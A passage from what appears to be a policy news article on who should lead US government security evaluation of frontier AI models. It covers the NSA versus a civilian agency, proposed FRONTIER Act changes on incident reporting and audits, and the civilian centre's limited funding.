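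A related dispute is over which agency should lead. The NSA has some of the government's best hackers and defenders and can use secret intelligence. OpenAI and others in the industry want a civilian agency to evaluate models, according to Horizon. A civilian body can publish its findings more easily and has no spying mission that might give it a reason to keep a flaw secret. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP that she hopes for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who serve the public.

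The NSA could warn developers and test their systems by attacking them, while a civilian body set the security standard and checked whether each company met it. This separation would keep the NSA from assessing defences it had helped to design. The civilian body that would take this role has $10 million and an acting director, so it couldn't do it now.

The new Congress may choose differently. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes. Democrats will have at least 56 votes in the Senate, but most contested bills need 60, and Trump could veto any bill that passes.

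Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress involved. Nguyen wants it to write the main parts of NSPM-11 into law and fund the staff, computing power and independent evaluation they require. Binding standards would need that money as much as voluntary partnerships do. If Congress passed strict rules but left the civilian centre's funding at $10 million, the 29 people it could afford would have to write the standards, inspect every frontier developer and keep testing new models.
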